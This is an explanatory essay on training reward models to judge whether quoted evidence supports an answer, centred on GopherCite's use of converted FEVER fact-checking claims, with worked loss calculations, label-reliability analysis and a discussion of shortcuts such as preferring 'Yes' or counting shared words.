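# Using fact-checking data to teach reward models whether evidence supports an answer

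## What it takes to judge whether evidence supports an answer

Many question-answering systems built on language models show a source with each answer, often a passage quoted from a web page. The quotation saves the reader a search if it supports the answer. People cannot grade every output during training, so developers need an automatic way to score an answer together with its evidence. They usually use a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to give answers scores that predict which one people would prefer.

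A reward model can misjudge answers that differ from the ones it was trained on. Ready-made question sets favour short answers copied from the source, while users often want an explanation. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how a DeepMind team met this problem while building GopherCite, a system that answers with verbatim quotations, and added converted fact-checking claims to the reward model's training data. Understanding why these claims might help requires knowing how a reward model learns and what "support" means.

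### Learning from comparisons

A person sees a question and two answers, each with its evidence, and picks the better one. That record is a comparison. The reward model gives the answers scores s₁ and s₂, and the logistic function turns the difference between them into a probability:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

When the two scores are equal, the probability that answer 1 is preferred is one half, and it approaches 1 as answer 1's score rises above the other's. The formula comes from Bradley and Terry's 1952 model of paired preferences. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues fitted it to people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Training adjusts the model to lower the cross-entropy between its probabilities and the human choices. When a person clearly prefers one answer, this loss is the negative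 logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer.

Suppose answer 1 scores 1.2 and answer 2 scores 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69 that people prefer answer 1. If the rater chose answer 1, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater chose answer 2, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. For a tie, Christiano and colleagues split the label evenly, so that equal scores give the lowest loss. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. Under that assumption, no choice gets a probability below 0.05, so a single careless label adds at most about 3.0 to the loss.

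Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that this loss constrains only the difference between scores. Scores of 6.2 and 5.4 would give the same 0.69. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, so it can't show that an answer is supported. The label also doesn't record why an answer won. Menick and colleagues told raters to prefer an answer that was both reasonable and backed by its evidence over one that was not. Beyond that, raters could go by helpfulness, shorter evidence or more natural English. A reward model may fit such labels by relying on whichever of these features is easiest to detect.

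### Plausible, supported and true

An answer is *plausible* if it is a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question, regardless of its evidence. It is *supported* if the evidence shown is enough, by itself, to convince a reader that the whole answer is true. GopherCite's raters marked both properties, and an answer can easily have one without the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, the system replied that strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a trivia page containing that statement. The quotation fully supports the answer, but the answer doesn't explain anything, and raters marked it supported and not plausible.

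The opposite happened with a question about the day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3". The system answered with a date, Saturday 17th March, 1977, as a good reply would, but the verse it quoted contains no date.

An answer can be supported by its evidence and still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page on the company's slogan. Raters accepted this as plausible and supported. A strict reader might object that the page shows only that the slogan exists, and Menick and colleagues call such answers supported only "in a way". Even so, support and truth differed widely on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of one GopherCite version's answers supported and plausible. When raters judged the same answers without the evidence, against a list of trusted correct answers, they found only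 22.2% truthful and informative.

An answer can also be true but unsupported. For example, no US president has been an AI researcher, but no short quotation could establish that, because a reader would need to know the occupations of all the presidents.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test whether a source P supports a statement s by asking whether an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to P, s". They deliberately leave out whether s is true and measure the trustworthiness of the source separately. Short answers may need context before they can be tested. "He was 25 years old" cannot be checked until the conversation supplies who "he" is and when he was 25, and a bare "no" contains even less information. Judging support therefore requires the question as well as the answer and the evidence.

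In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same separation between support and correctness in a verifier, a model that reads a statement with its evidence and outputs a support label or probability. They ran it on 843 biomedical research questions labelled with whether each study's conclusion was yes or no. The verifier's agreement with those labels had a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. They had expected this, since the verifier checks whether a passage backs a claim and can't determine whether a conclusion is correct. A reward model trained to recognise support has the same limit, so even a perfect one could accept a false claim if the quoted passage supports it.

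### Answers that copy and answers that do not

An *extractive* answer is a span of words copied from the source. A *non-extractive* answer, such as a yes or no, a paraphrase or an explanation, does not appear there word for word. In *open-ended question answering*, questions call for free-form explanations and have no single short correct span, so most answers are non-extractive.

The table lists several answers to questions about this short passage, adapted from an example by Rashkin and colleagues: "George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943. His debut solo album was Wonderwall Music, released in November 1968." It also shows how many of each answer's words occur in the passage.

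| Question | Answer | Kind | Words found in passage | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was Harrison's first solo album? | Wonderwall Music | copied span | 2 of 2 | yes |
| When did he first put out a record of his own? | Towards the end of the sixties | paraphrase | 0 of 6 | yes |
| How old was he when it came out? | 25 | inference | 1 of 1 | yes |
| Did it come out after 1970? | No | denial | 0 of 1 | yes |
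| Did it come out in November 1968? | His debut solo album was not released in November 1968 | false denial | 9 of 10 | no |

Matching words is enough to judge the copied span. A program can find "Wonderwall Music" in the passage and check that "solo album" from the question appears beside it. Word matching fails on the other answers. The paraphrase shares no words with its source. "No" shares none either, but neither would "Yes", so counting shared words can't show which one is supported. The false denial shares almost all of its words with its source, even though it is the only unsupported answer in the table.

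The inference is the oddest case, because "25" occurs in the passage only as the day of the month on which Harrison was born. If he had been born on the 20th, he would still have been 25 in November 1968, but a word-matching program would have preferred "20". Working out the age properly requires subtracting one date from another and taking "his" to refer to Harrison. Rashkin and colleagues note that the second step rests on common sense and cultural knowledge.

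Goo and colleagues tested how well word matching finds supporting evidence, using 1,375 questions about research papers for which human annotators had marked the passage supporting the answer. They compared BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query, with a language model, Gemma-4-26B. On the half of the questions where answer and passage shared the most vocabulary, each method ranked the right passage first 88.6% of the time. On the quarter where answer and passage shared the least, that rate fell to 30% for BM25 and 53% for the language model.

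Judging whether a passage supports a claim is a different task from finding the passage, and word overlap seems nearly useless for judging. On a set of scientific claims with human labels, Goo and colleagues measured the overlap between claim and evidence on a scale where 1 means identical vocabulary. It averaged 0.064 when the evidence supported the claim and 0.055 when the evidence refuted it. Their verifier did separate the two groups, with an average support probability of 0.83 for supported claims and 0.50 for refuted ones, but 0.50 is still high for claims that the evidence contradicts.

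Trained verifiers can also reject good paraphrases. *SEVA* (2026), which presents a verifier of that name, gives an example in which the source described a regulation enacted "with the goal of lowering greenhouse gas output" and the claim said that a policy "was implemented to reduce emissions". The verifier rejected the claim on the grounds that "emissions" is the broader term. *SEVA* attributes this to a training reward that was higher for naming a specific error than for passing a claim, so unfamiliar wording was not the only cause.

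Suppose a reward model has learned a crude rule that scores an answer at twice the share of its words that occur in the evidence. When the question is which album was Harrison's first solo album, the model compares the correct answer, "Wonderwall Music", with "Abbey Road". The scores are 2 and 0, so the right answer gets a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Thousands of comparisons like this would barely change the rule. But when the question is whether the album appeared in November 1968, the model compares a correct "Yes" with the false denial from the table. The scores are 0 and 1.8, so the right answer gets a probability of 0.14 and the loss is 1.95.

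Examples are out-of-distribution when they differ from the training examples in question type, answer form, domain or source. Here, the *out-of-distribution gap* is the accuracy in judging support that a reward model loses when it is trained mainly on extractive answers and has to score non-extractive ones. Testing the model on more copied spans will not reveal this gap, because a model that compares meanings and a model that counts words can score equally well on them.

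Any serious reward model is less crude than this rule, since developers start from a pretrained language model that already handles paraphrase to some degree. Still, results from related problems suggest that the gap is unlikely to be zero in practice. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that strong models trained on preference labels from weaker ones could look successful on matched test data while failing to transfer to other preference datasets. Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models for reasoning tasks still lose accuracy when the domain, difficulty or reasoning format changes. Neither work concerns quoted evidence, so the size of the gap here still has to be measured.

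### Verification data and entailment data

An obvious remedy is to add training examples on which word matching fails. *Verification data*, which pair claims with evidence and a label of supported, refuted or undecided, offer a large supply. The best-known set, FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), contains 185,445 claims and is still used to test fact-checking systems in late 2026.

Annotators made the claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Each annotator received a sentence from the introduction of a popular page and wrote simple factual claims based on it. To stop the claims from being mere rewordings, Thorne and colleagues also supplied the opening sentences of the pages linked from the original. A sentence listing India's neighbours could thus yield the claim that India borders the world's most populous country, as the page on China then described it. The annotators next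 changed each claim in up to six ways. From "Barack Obama toured the UK" the guidelines derive these examples:

- a rephrasing, that President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom;
- a negation, that Obama has never been to the UK before;
- a substitution of something similar, that he visited France;
- a substitution of something dissimilar, that he attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner;
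- a more specific claim, that he made a state visit to London;
- a more general claim, that he visited a country in the EU.

The rephrasing, the negation and the more general claim closely match the paraphrase, the denial and the inference in the Harrison table. Annotators had trouble with negations. Most tended simply to insert "not", which can leave a clue to the label in the wording, and Thorne and colleagues redesigned the interface to discourage this. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) discusses a subtler claim from the same collection, that Labor Day is "incapable" of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. Wikipedia's sentence describes the holiday as honouring those contributions. The language model tested in the paper wrote in its reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim, but then gave "supported" as its verdict.

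In a separate labelling task, annotators knew which page a claim came from but did not see the original sentence. They had to find evidence themselves and choose among *supported*, *refuted* and *not enough information*. For supported and refuted claims, they marked the sentences that justified the label. Under the guideline, they judged whether those sentences alone would give them strong reason to believe the claim true or false. This test is close to what "supported" meant to GopherCite's raters, which is why the data look suitable for training a reward model. For 16.82% of the claims, the evidence requires a combination of several sentences.

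A reader still has to decide how much inference to allow. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators not to treat "Shakira is a Colombian singer" as refuting the claim that Shakira is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships. Unless the evidence was more explicit, the label should be *not enough information*. Annotators did not always agree on such cases. On 7,506 claims that five people each labelled, kappa was 0.68, which is well above chance but far from unanimous. Thorne and colleagues also checked 227 examples by hand and judged 91.2% of them correct. Most of the errors had the right label but insufficient evidence, which is worse for training a judge of evidence than a wrong label with sufficient evidence.

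*Entailment data*, also called natural language inference data, is similar to FEVER but older. It consists of sentence pairs, each with a label for whether the first sentence implies the second (*entailment*), contradicts it (*contradiction*) or leaves it open (*neutral*). Given the sentence about Harrison's debut album, "the album came out in the 1960s" is an entailment, "the album came out in 1971" is a contradiction and "the album sold well" is neutral. These labels correspond to FEVER's *supported*, *refuted* and *not enough information*. However, an entailment example supplies the passage, typically one sentence, whereas a fact-checker has to find the evidence and may have to combine pieces of it. *Neutral* therefore means only that the supplied passage leaves the claim open, while *not enough information* means that the FEVER annotator found nothing in Wikipedia to settle it.

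In 2018, Thorne and colleagues gave a model trained on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus the correct FEVER evidence, and it scored 38.54%, where guessing would give about 33%. The same type of model trained on FEVER scored between 80.82% and 88.00%, depending on how they chose evidence sentences for the undecided claims, which have none marked. The model was small by later standards, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would do. But it shows that models can learn different things from datasets that share a labelling scheme, which is a reason to test whether training on FEVER transfers to open-ended answers.

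### A better judge and better answers

The case for verification data rests on two claims that need separate evidence. The first claim is that training on this data makes a reward model better at judging whether evidence supports an answer, especially a non-extractive one. Testing it requires comparing two reward models that differ only in whether they were trained on this data, using open-ended answers with trustworthy labels. The second claim is that a better reward model leads to better answers, which requires examining the answers a system gives when it uses that model.

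Developers use the judge mainly for reranking and reinforcement learning. In reranking, the system samples several answers and returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers train the answering model to give higher-scoring answers, commonly with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Liu and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy in tests may not match its performance in either role.

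Suppose a judge is wrong about only one unsupported answer in a hundred, but gives that one a top score. Among 64 independently sampled unsupported answers, the chance of at least one such mistake is 47%, and reranking will then select a wrongly scored answer. Reinforcement learning can make matters worse, because it changes the answering model in whatever direction raises the score, even when the score is wrong. If none of the 64 answers is supported, reranking with even a perfect judge can only return one of them or decline to answer.

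## How GopherCite turned fact-checking claims into reward-model training data

GopherCite is a fine-tuned version of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. The developers created part of its reward model's training data by turning FEVER claims into questions, each with a better and a worse answer. Menick and colleagues describe the conversion in an appendix to their paper.

### From question to quoted answer

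GopherCite passes the user's question to Google Search and retrieves up to ten of the resulting pages. The language model then writes several candidate answers, each followed by a page title and a quotation. While the model writes the quotation, the sampling program blocks any word that would depart from the source text, so the quotation is verbatim. The reward model scores each candidate together with its quotation, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If that score falls below a set threshold, the system can reply "I don't know" instead.

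Menick and colleagues first showed Gopher a few worked examples and had it generate tens of thousands of answers with quotations, which paid raters then judged. They fine-tuned Gopher on the answers that raters had marked both plausible and supported. They stopped after only 60 steps, which was enough to teach the format while keeping the model's answers varied. Raters then compared pairs of new answers, the comparisons trained the reward model, and reinforcement learning trained the answering model to get higher scores from it. The improved model supplied answers for the next round of rating. The team went through this loop four times on sets of short-answer questions, then twice more on ELI5, a collection of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask how and why things work.

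In the first screening for raters, 100 crowdworkers judged 20 comparisons that the researchers had already judged. Of these, 24 crowdworkers joined after reaching the required 85% agreement with the researchers on support, on plausibility and on overall preference. The pool eventually grew to 113 people.

The reward model started from a smaller, 7-billion-parameter Gopher-family model. Its input is the question, the answer and the quotation, without the rest of the page. Menick and colleagues restricted the input so that the model would use the same information as the raters. This also makes its task similar to fact-checking, so a FEVER claim with its marked evidence fits the input with little alteration.

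### One loss for preference, one for support

The reward model has two outputs: a score for ranking answers, and a probability that an answer is both supported and plausible. Its training loss is the average of a loss for each:

Loss = ½ × (−ln P) + ½ × (−ln Q)

P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice between the two answers, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Q is the probability it gave to the rater's judgment of whether an answer was both supported and plausible.

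In the earlier pair, the answers scored 1.2 and 0.4, the rater chose the first, and the preference loss was 0.37. If the rater also marked the first answer as supported and plausible, and the model gave that a probability of 0.8, the second loss for that answer is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If the rater did not mark the other answer as both supported and plausible, and the model gave it a 0.3 probability of being both, its loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. These two losses average 0.29, and averaging that with the preference loss gives a full loss of 0.33.

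When both answers in a pair are unsupported, a preference comparison records only which one the rater disliked less, while the supported-and-plausible label marks both as failures. But the label combines two properties. The strawberry answer had a supporting quotation but explained nothing, and the date given for the poem "9-3" was a reasonable reply without evidence. Both get the same negative label, so the model can't learn from that label alone which fault an answer has.

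### A training set made mostly of short answers

An appendix breaks the reward model's comparisons down by source.

| Source | Kind of question | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | factual queries typed into Google | 17,954 | 54.0% |
| TriviaQA | trivia | 3,856 | 11.6% |
| SQuAD | questions about a Wikipedia passage | 277 | 0.8% |
| ELI5 | requests for an explanation | 5,338 | 16.1% |
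| FEVER, converted | claims turned into questions | 5,817 | 17.5% |
| Total | | 33,242 | 100% |

Without FEVER, 81% of the comparisons come from the three short-answer sets and 19% from ELI5. Reinforcement learning used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions, because Menick and colleagues wanted to prioritise non-extractive answers. The answering model was therefore trained mainly on the type of question that was least common in the reward model's comparisons. Adding FEVER raised the share of comparisons from outside the short-answer sets from 19% to 34%.

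The paper's main text misleadingly describes all 33,242 comparisons as human-rated. That total includes the 5,817 conversions, whose preferences were assigned automatically, so raters compared the answers in only 27,425 pairs. The main text also names Natural Questions and ELI5 as the chief sources, followed by "a few additional datasets in smaller number", although FEVER contributed more comparisons than ELI5.

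The source of a question only roughly predicts the form of its answer. Menick and colleagues print seven randomly chosen ELI5 questions with GopherCite's answers, and every answer repeats at least five consecutive words of its quotation. When asked what makes Swiss watches so sought after, the system replied that they "cover the entire price range", a phrase it copied from the page it quoted. Most of these answers are copied phrases joined by a few words, so the finished system's answers were closer to extraction than the label "non-extractive" suggests. The reward model might be partly responsible, if it favoured answers that resemble their evidence, but seven examples aren't enough to separate its influence from the answering model's own tendencies.

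Two of the seven questions can be answered yes or no, such as whether Tor websites get free domains. Converted claims are much more like these two than the other five, which ask how or why.

### Four conversions of one claim

Menick and colleagues used FEVER data to add a "mode of question answering that is non-extractive" and to make the reward model better at verifying that evidence supports an answer. They included only the claims that FEVER's annotators had labelled supported or refuted.

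Their own example is the claim "Roman Atwood is a content creator". Assume that the annotators labelled it as supported, on the strength of a sentence about the videos he posts online. The four conversions then give these comparisons:

| Type | Question | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is it true that Roman Atwood is a content creator? | "Yes", quoting the sentence about his videos | "No", quoting the same sentence |
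| B | Who is Roman Atwood? | "Roman Atwood is a content creator", quoting the sentence about his videos | "It is not true that Roman Atwood is a content creator", quoting the same sentence |
| A2 | Is it true that Roman Atwood is a content creator? | "Yes", quoting the sentence about his videos | "Yes", quoting random sentences |
| B2 | Who is Roman Atwood? | "Roman Atwood is a content creator", quoting the sentence about his videos | The same answer, quoting random sentences |

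Pairs of types A and B use the same quotation with different answers, so the model has to work out which answer the evidence favours. In types A2 and B2, only the quotation changes, and a model could often reject the random sentences by their topic alone.

The questions for types A and A2 come from fixed templates. Besides "Is it true that", these include adding only a question mark after the claim, or following it with "Do you agree?". The affirmative answer varies between "Yes", "This is correct" and "It is true". For types B and B2, Gopher generated the questions when prompted with a few examples. These questions are closer to what a user might type, but they are more prone to error because the claim may not be a good answer to the generated question.

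For a refuted claim, the preference in types A and B is reversed. FEVER's guidelines include the claim that Barack Obama has never been to the UK, derived from a sentence about his tour of the country. For the question "Is it true that Barack Obama has never been to the UK?", the preferred answer is "No". In type B, the preferred answer would be "It is not true that Barack Obama has never been to the UK". The evidence supports that answer, but hardly anyone would write it.

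Refuted claims cause another problem in type B. If the claim had been that Roman Atwood is a senator, the preferred reply to "Who is Roman Atwood?" would be that it is not true that he is a senator. Even if a quotation supports this, the reply doesn't say who he is. GopherCite's raters would probably have marked it as supported but not plausible. When a claim is supported, Menick and colleagues specify that the winning answer counts as preferred, supported and plausible. For refuted claims in type B, they specify only that the negated answer is preferred, so it is unclear what labels the second half of the loss used.

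The team's 5,817 comparisons used at most about 3% of FEVER's 185,445 claims. They don't explain why they stopped there or how many comparisons were of each type. Cost is very unlikely to have been the reason, since a template can convert thousands of claims for almost nothing. They may have wanted to keep artificial examples from outweighing the human ratings.

### How reliable the automatic labels were

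To check the conversion, the researchers rated 50 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the automatic preference 87% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 94%. (Since 87% of 50 is 43.5, they may have counted a tie as half or left some pairs out.) At that rate, they would have disputed about 760 of the 5,817 labels, though the interval allows for anywhere from about 350 to 1,450.

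This is no worse than the standard for human raters, who needed 85% agreement to join the pool. Some of the disagreement may also have come from FEVER itself, since Thorne and colleagues found faults in about 9% of the examples they checked. But the kind of error matters too. Human raters' mistakes are partly random, so a model trained on thousands of ratings tends to average them out. A faulty template repeats the same mistake on every similar claim, and a reward model can learn that pattern as if it were a preference.

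Menick and colleagues don't report agreement rates for each type. If the 50 comparisons were split evenly among the four types, agreement could have been perfect for three and no better than chance for the fourth, and the overall rate would still have been about 87%. Type B is the most likely to have had low agreement, because its questions were machine-written and its denials were awkward. A few hundred ratings, reported by type, would have shown whether agreement was low for any of them.

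### What the whole system achieved

The main evaluation used 115 questions from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5. Several raters judged each answer, and the majority decided whether it was both supported and plausible. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Answering model | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first answer | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 36.4 ± 7.2 |
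| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0 ± 6.1 | 57.9 ± 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 46.3 ± 7.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, reranked | 74.8 ± 6.7 (best of 64) | 66.9 ± 7.0 (best of 16) |

For comparison, the human-selected answers and paragraphs in Natural Questions passed 83.5% of the time. ELI5 has no equivalent, but answers from a version of Gopher that had only seen examples passed 42.1% of the time when the best-matching sentences were attached as evidence.

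Using the reward model to choose the best of 64 answers from the fine-tuned model added 30 percentage points on Natural Questions and 22 on ELI5. The difference is larger as a share of the failures that reranking could have removed. It eliminated 60% of them on Natural Questions and 34% on ELI5. The smaller gain on ELI5 could be because the reward model was trained mostly on short answers, or because good explanations were rare among the 64 candidates. In the second case, a better reward model would have had no better answers to choose from.

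On ELI5, the share of answers that raters found plausible fell as the reward model chose among more answers from the reinforcement-learning model, which suggests a weakness in the reward model. With more candidates, it may have found more answers that it overrates, such as ones that match their quotation closely but miss the point of the question. Best-of-16 is the headline result for the reinforcement-learning model because it did better than the other sample sizes in the same evaluation. Picking the best of several noisy results makes the winner look somewhat better than it is.

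The ELI5 questions were also easier than average. Menick and colleagues wanted to compare GopherCite with human answers that cite a source, so they kept only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link and was of moderate length. They acknowledge that this filter favours well-posed questions that can be answered with evidence.

Abstention improved the results further. When the system answered only the 70% of questions with the highest reward scores, over 90% of its answers passed on Natural Questions and over 80% on ELI5. Thresholds based on the answering model's own probabilities did worse. The success of the reward threshold is a little surprising, because the preference loss constrains only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so scores need not be comparable between questions. The supported-and-plausible loss may have helped, since its prediction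 and the reward score come from mostly the same network.

The threshold is crude, though. The overall pass rates imply that up to 57% of the answers it withheld on Natural Questions, and up to 36% on ELI5, would have passed. In their public announcement, *GopherCite* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues nevertheless call this mechanism a core contribution. They also say that the system answered fact-seeking questions "correctly" about 80% of the time, which goes beyond what the raters were asked to judge.

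Many of GopherCite's supported answers on TruthfulQA were untrue, and learning to cite evidence had made almost no difference to how often the model's answers were both truthful and informative. Plain Gopher, with a standard question-answering prompt and no quotations, gave such answers 21.2% of the time, compared with 22.2% for GopherCite. Truthfulness alone fell from 31.0% to 22.4%. TruthfulQA counts a noncommittal reply as truthful, and almost 10% of Gopher's answers were truthful without being informative. The whole drop occurred because GopherCite, which the team had trained always to answer, gave virtually none of these.

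Menick and colleagues point out that some of these errors come from the format itself. If no web page denies that Red Bull gives people wings, the model can find a quote to support the false answer but not the truthful one.

### No comparison with and without FEVER

Menick and colleagues don't compare a reward model trained with FEVER to one trained without it, either in the paper or in its appendices. They vary the size of the answering model, the number of candidates, the use of reinforcement learning and the rule for abstaining. FEVER appears only in the paper's description of the training data, and not in the public announcement.

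The closest the team came to testing the training mix was training a second reward model with the same architecture and another 4,000 ELI5 comparisons, which raised the share of ELI5 from 16% to 25%. An appendix plots abstention curves for this model without discussing them, and all the main results come from the first model. Both models were trained on the FEVER data, so the curves could only show the value of more human ratings.

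The results above therefore don't show that the FEVER data helped. The reward model also started from a pretrained language model, and its training included 5,338 comparisons of ELI5 answers and a separate loss for support. Any of these might explain why it worked on explanations. The converted FEVER claims might have helped, had no effect or done slight harm.

Repeating the main evaluation with a second reward model would not have been enough either. If two systems with true pass rates of around 67% were tested on separate sets of 121 ELI5 questions, their pass rates would need to differ by about 17 points to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 115 Natural Questions and a pass rate of 80%, the difference would need to be about 15 points. The reward model, with all its data, added only 22 points to the fine-tuned model on ELI5. FEVER made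 up less than a fifth of that data, but it would have had to produce most of the benefit for its effect to be reliably detected.

Testing both systems on the same questions helps, because differences in question difficulty cancel out. But if the two systems received different verdicts on one question in five, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect would be about 11 points. Detecting a 5-point improvement using a different set of questions for each system would take around 1,400 questions per system.

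A later evaluation gives a rough idea of how much these figures vary from one test to another. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) retested GopherCite with the same interface, again using 121 questions from the ELI5 test set. They found that 59% of its answers passed, with a margin of 7.4 points, compared with 66.9% before. The 8-point difference could be due to chance, and different raters or a lucky choice of sample size in the first study could also have contributed. An effect of FEVER would have to be distinguishable from variation of this size.

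Testing the reward model directly would have taken much less work. The researchers had already rated a held-out set of ELI5 comparisons, and they used the model's accuracy on it to decide when to stop training. They could have trained the model again without the 5,817 examples converted from FEVER and compared the two accuracies to answer the narrower question of whether FEVER improved the reward model, but they published neither figure.

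### What other systems did

OpenAI dealt with the mismatch between training and use more directly. *WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, describes a system that browses the web and answers with references. The team collected about 21,500 comparisons, 98% of them on ELI5 questions, and trained the final reward models on about 16,000. That is roughly three times as many ELI5 comparisons as GopherCite's reward model had. ELI5 also supplied 90% of the questions for reinforcement learning, so the reward models were used on much the same questions as they were trained on, and the team had less reason to borrow data from another task.

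On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, far above GopherCite's results. This gap can't be credited to the training mix, because WebGPT used a different base model, learned to search from human demonstrations and could combine several references in one answer. Menick and colleagues also note that some of those demonstrations avoided answering the question, and TruthfulQA counts such answers as true.

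DeepMind's next system of this type was Sparrow, a dialogue agent that Glaese and colleagues presented six months after GopherCite. Its preference model was based on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and kept the additional loss for supported and plausible answers. Glaese and colleagues found that this loss, and another for comparisons in which every response was bad, improved preference prediction, but they give no figures. They also reused 23,412 of GopherCite's comparisons, about a third of their total.

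It's unclear whether the GopherCite data reused for Sparrow included any converted claims. The description of Sparrow's data doesn't mention FEVER, and the paper doesn't cite it. The number of examples reused is smaller than GopherCite's 27,425 human-rated pairs, and it doesn't match any combination of the counts for GopherCite's five sources. Glaese and colleagues do refer to the data "collected for GopherCite", which suggests human ratings. They didn't test the effect of FEVER either.

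Glaese and colleagues used a different kind of manufactured example to penalise off-topic replies. To each comparison they added a response from an unrelated conversation, which the model had to learn to rank below the one the rater chose. This resembles types A2 and B2, but with a random answer instead of a random quotation. It teaches relevance, whereas types A and B require the model to tell which of two relevant answers the evidence supports. Sparrow, too, often copied text word for word from its evidence, which Glaese and colleagues list as a limitation.

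On ELI5 questions, 54% of Sparrow's answers were supported and plausible, compared with 59% of GopherCite's, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet raters preferred Sparrow's answer 63% of the time, with a 90% interval from 56% to 70%. People can prefer one system's answers without finding them better supported, so a reward model that gets better at predicting preferences does not necessarily get better at judging evidence.

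## What the converted claims can teach, and the shortcuts they allow

GopherCite's developers did not measure how the FEVER data affected their reward model, but the converted comparisons show what a model could learn from them. Some of what it learns should carry over to open-ended answers. However, a model could also get most of the comparisons right without checking an answer against its quotation.

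### The argument for transfer

Types A and B pair both answers with the same quotation, so the reward model can't use the quotation's topic to tell which answer is right. For the question about Roman Atwood, it has to work out that someone who posts videos online is creating content. Comparisons between short copied answers seldom require this kind of inference, because the right answer usually appears word for word in its quotation.

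Refuted claims supply examples of answers that contradict the evidence. A span copied from a passage may not answer the question, but it rarely contradicts the passage. A reward model trained mostly on copied spans therefore gets few examples of answers that share a quotation's subject and vocabulary but contradict its meaning. The false denial about George Harrison's debut album was one such answer. Contradiction examples were also valuable in experiments with BoolQ, a set of naturally asked yes-or-no questions.

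Type B could help by penalising a reward model that only counts words. The rule from the Harrison example scores an answer at twice the share of its words that occur in the evidence. Suppose the quotation contains "Roman", "Atwood", "is" and "a", but not "content creator". Four of the claim's six words are in the quotation, so it scores 1.33. The denial, "It is not true that Roman Atwood is a content creator", has five of its eleven words there (counting "is" twice) and scores 0.91. The rule therefore gives the claim a probability of 0.60, whether or not the quotation supports it. Every refuted claim of this form gives the rule a loss of 0.93, which pushes training towards something better than counting words.

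The converted claims only partly resemble open-ended answers. FEVER's claims average 9.4 tokens (words or punctuation marks), and annotators wrote each one to contain a single piece of information. When asked why an iPhone's touch screen doesn't work with gloves on, GopherCite answered that the gloves block the electric charge that passes through the moisture in the fingertips. That answer gives a cause as well as a fact, and a longer explanation may contain several of each. The converted claims can teach a model to check one statement at a time, but they give it very little practice with answers that the evidence only partly supports.

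### How a model could skip the comparison

Suppose a reward model never compares the answer with the quotation. Its score for a question q, an answer a and a quotation e is then the sum of two separate parts:

score = g(q, a) + f(q, e)

g measures how good the answer looks for the question, and f measures how well the quotation fits the question. In types A and B, f is the same on both sides and cancels, so the comparison depends only on g. In types A2 and B2, g cancels and the comparison depends only on f.

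A model like this could get all four types right if g gave higher scores to answers that look true and f gave higher scores to quotations on the right topic. The additional loss for supported and plausible answers wouldn't rule this out, because the model could mark an answer as supported whenever f and g were both high. The table lists the simplest cues that would be enough.

| Type | What differs between the two answers | What the comparison should teach | Cheapest cue |
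|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Yes" or "No" | whether the quotation bears out the claim | telltale wording in the claim, prior knowledge of the fact, or a habit of preferring "Yes" |
| B | the claim or its denial | whether the quotation bears out the claim | the same cues, with the habit now one of rejecting answers that begin "It is not true that" |
| A2 | the real quotation or random sentences | whether the quotation is enough to justify "Yes" or "No" | words that the question shares with the real quotation |
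| B2 | the real quotation or random sentences | whether the quotation is enough to justify the statement | words that the answer shares with the real quotation |

Preferring affirmative answers is the easiest shortcut to quantify. FEVER's training set has 80,035 supported claims and 29,775 refuted ones, according to Thorne and colleagues, so 72.9% of the claims that GopherCite could use were supported. If Menick and colleagues sampled these claims at random, always preferring the affirmative answer would be right in about 73% of type A and B comparisons. They don't report the balance of their sample. They may have balanced the labels, or used FEVER's smaller development set, which has equal numbers of each label.

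If the affirmative answer is the preferred one in 73% of training pairs, a reward model with no other information would minimize its loss by scoring every affirmative answer 0.99 points higher, which is ln(0.729/0.271). This reduces the average loss only from 0.69 to 0.58, so the model can still lower its loss a lot by learning more. But if the advantage carried over to users' questions, the model would give a "yes" a 73% chance of beating an equally good "no".

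### Clues in the wording

A model can also learn to predict labels from the claims alone. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT classifier on FEVER claims without any evidence. It chose the correct label out of three 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A leading system that used the evidence scored about eight points higher.

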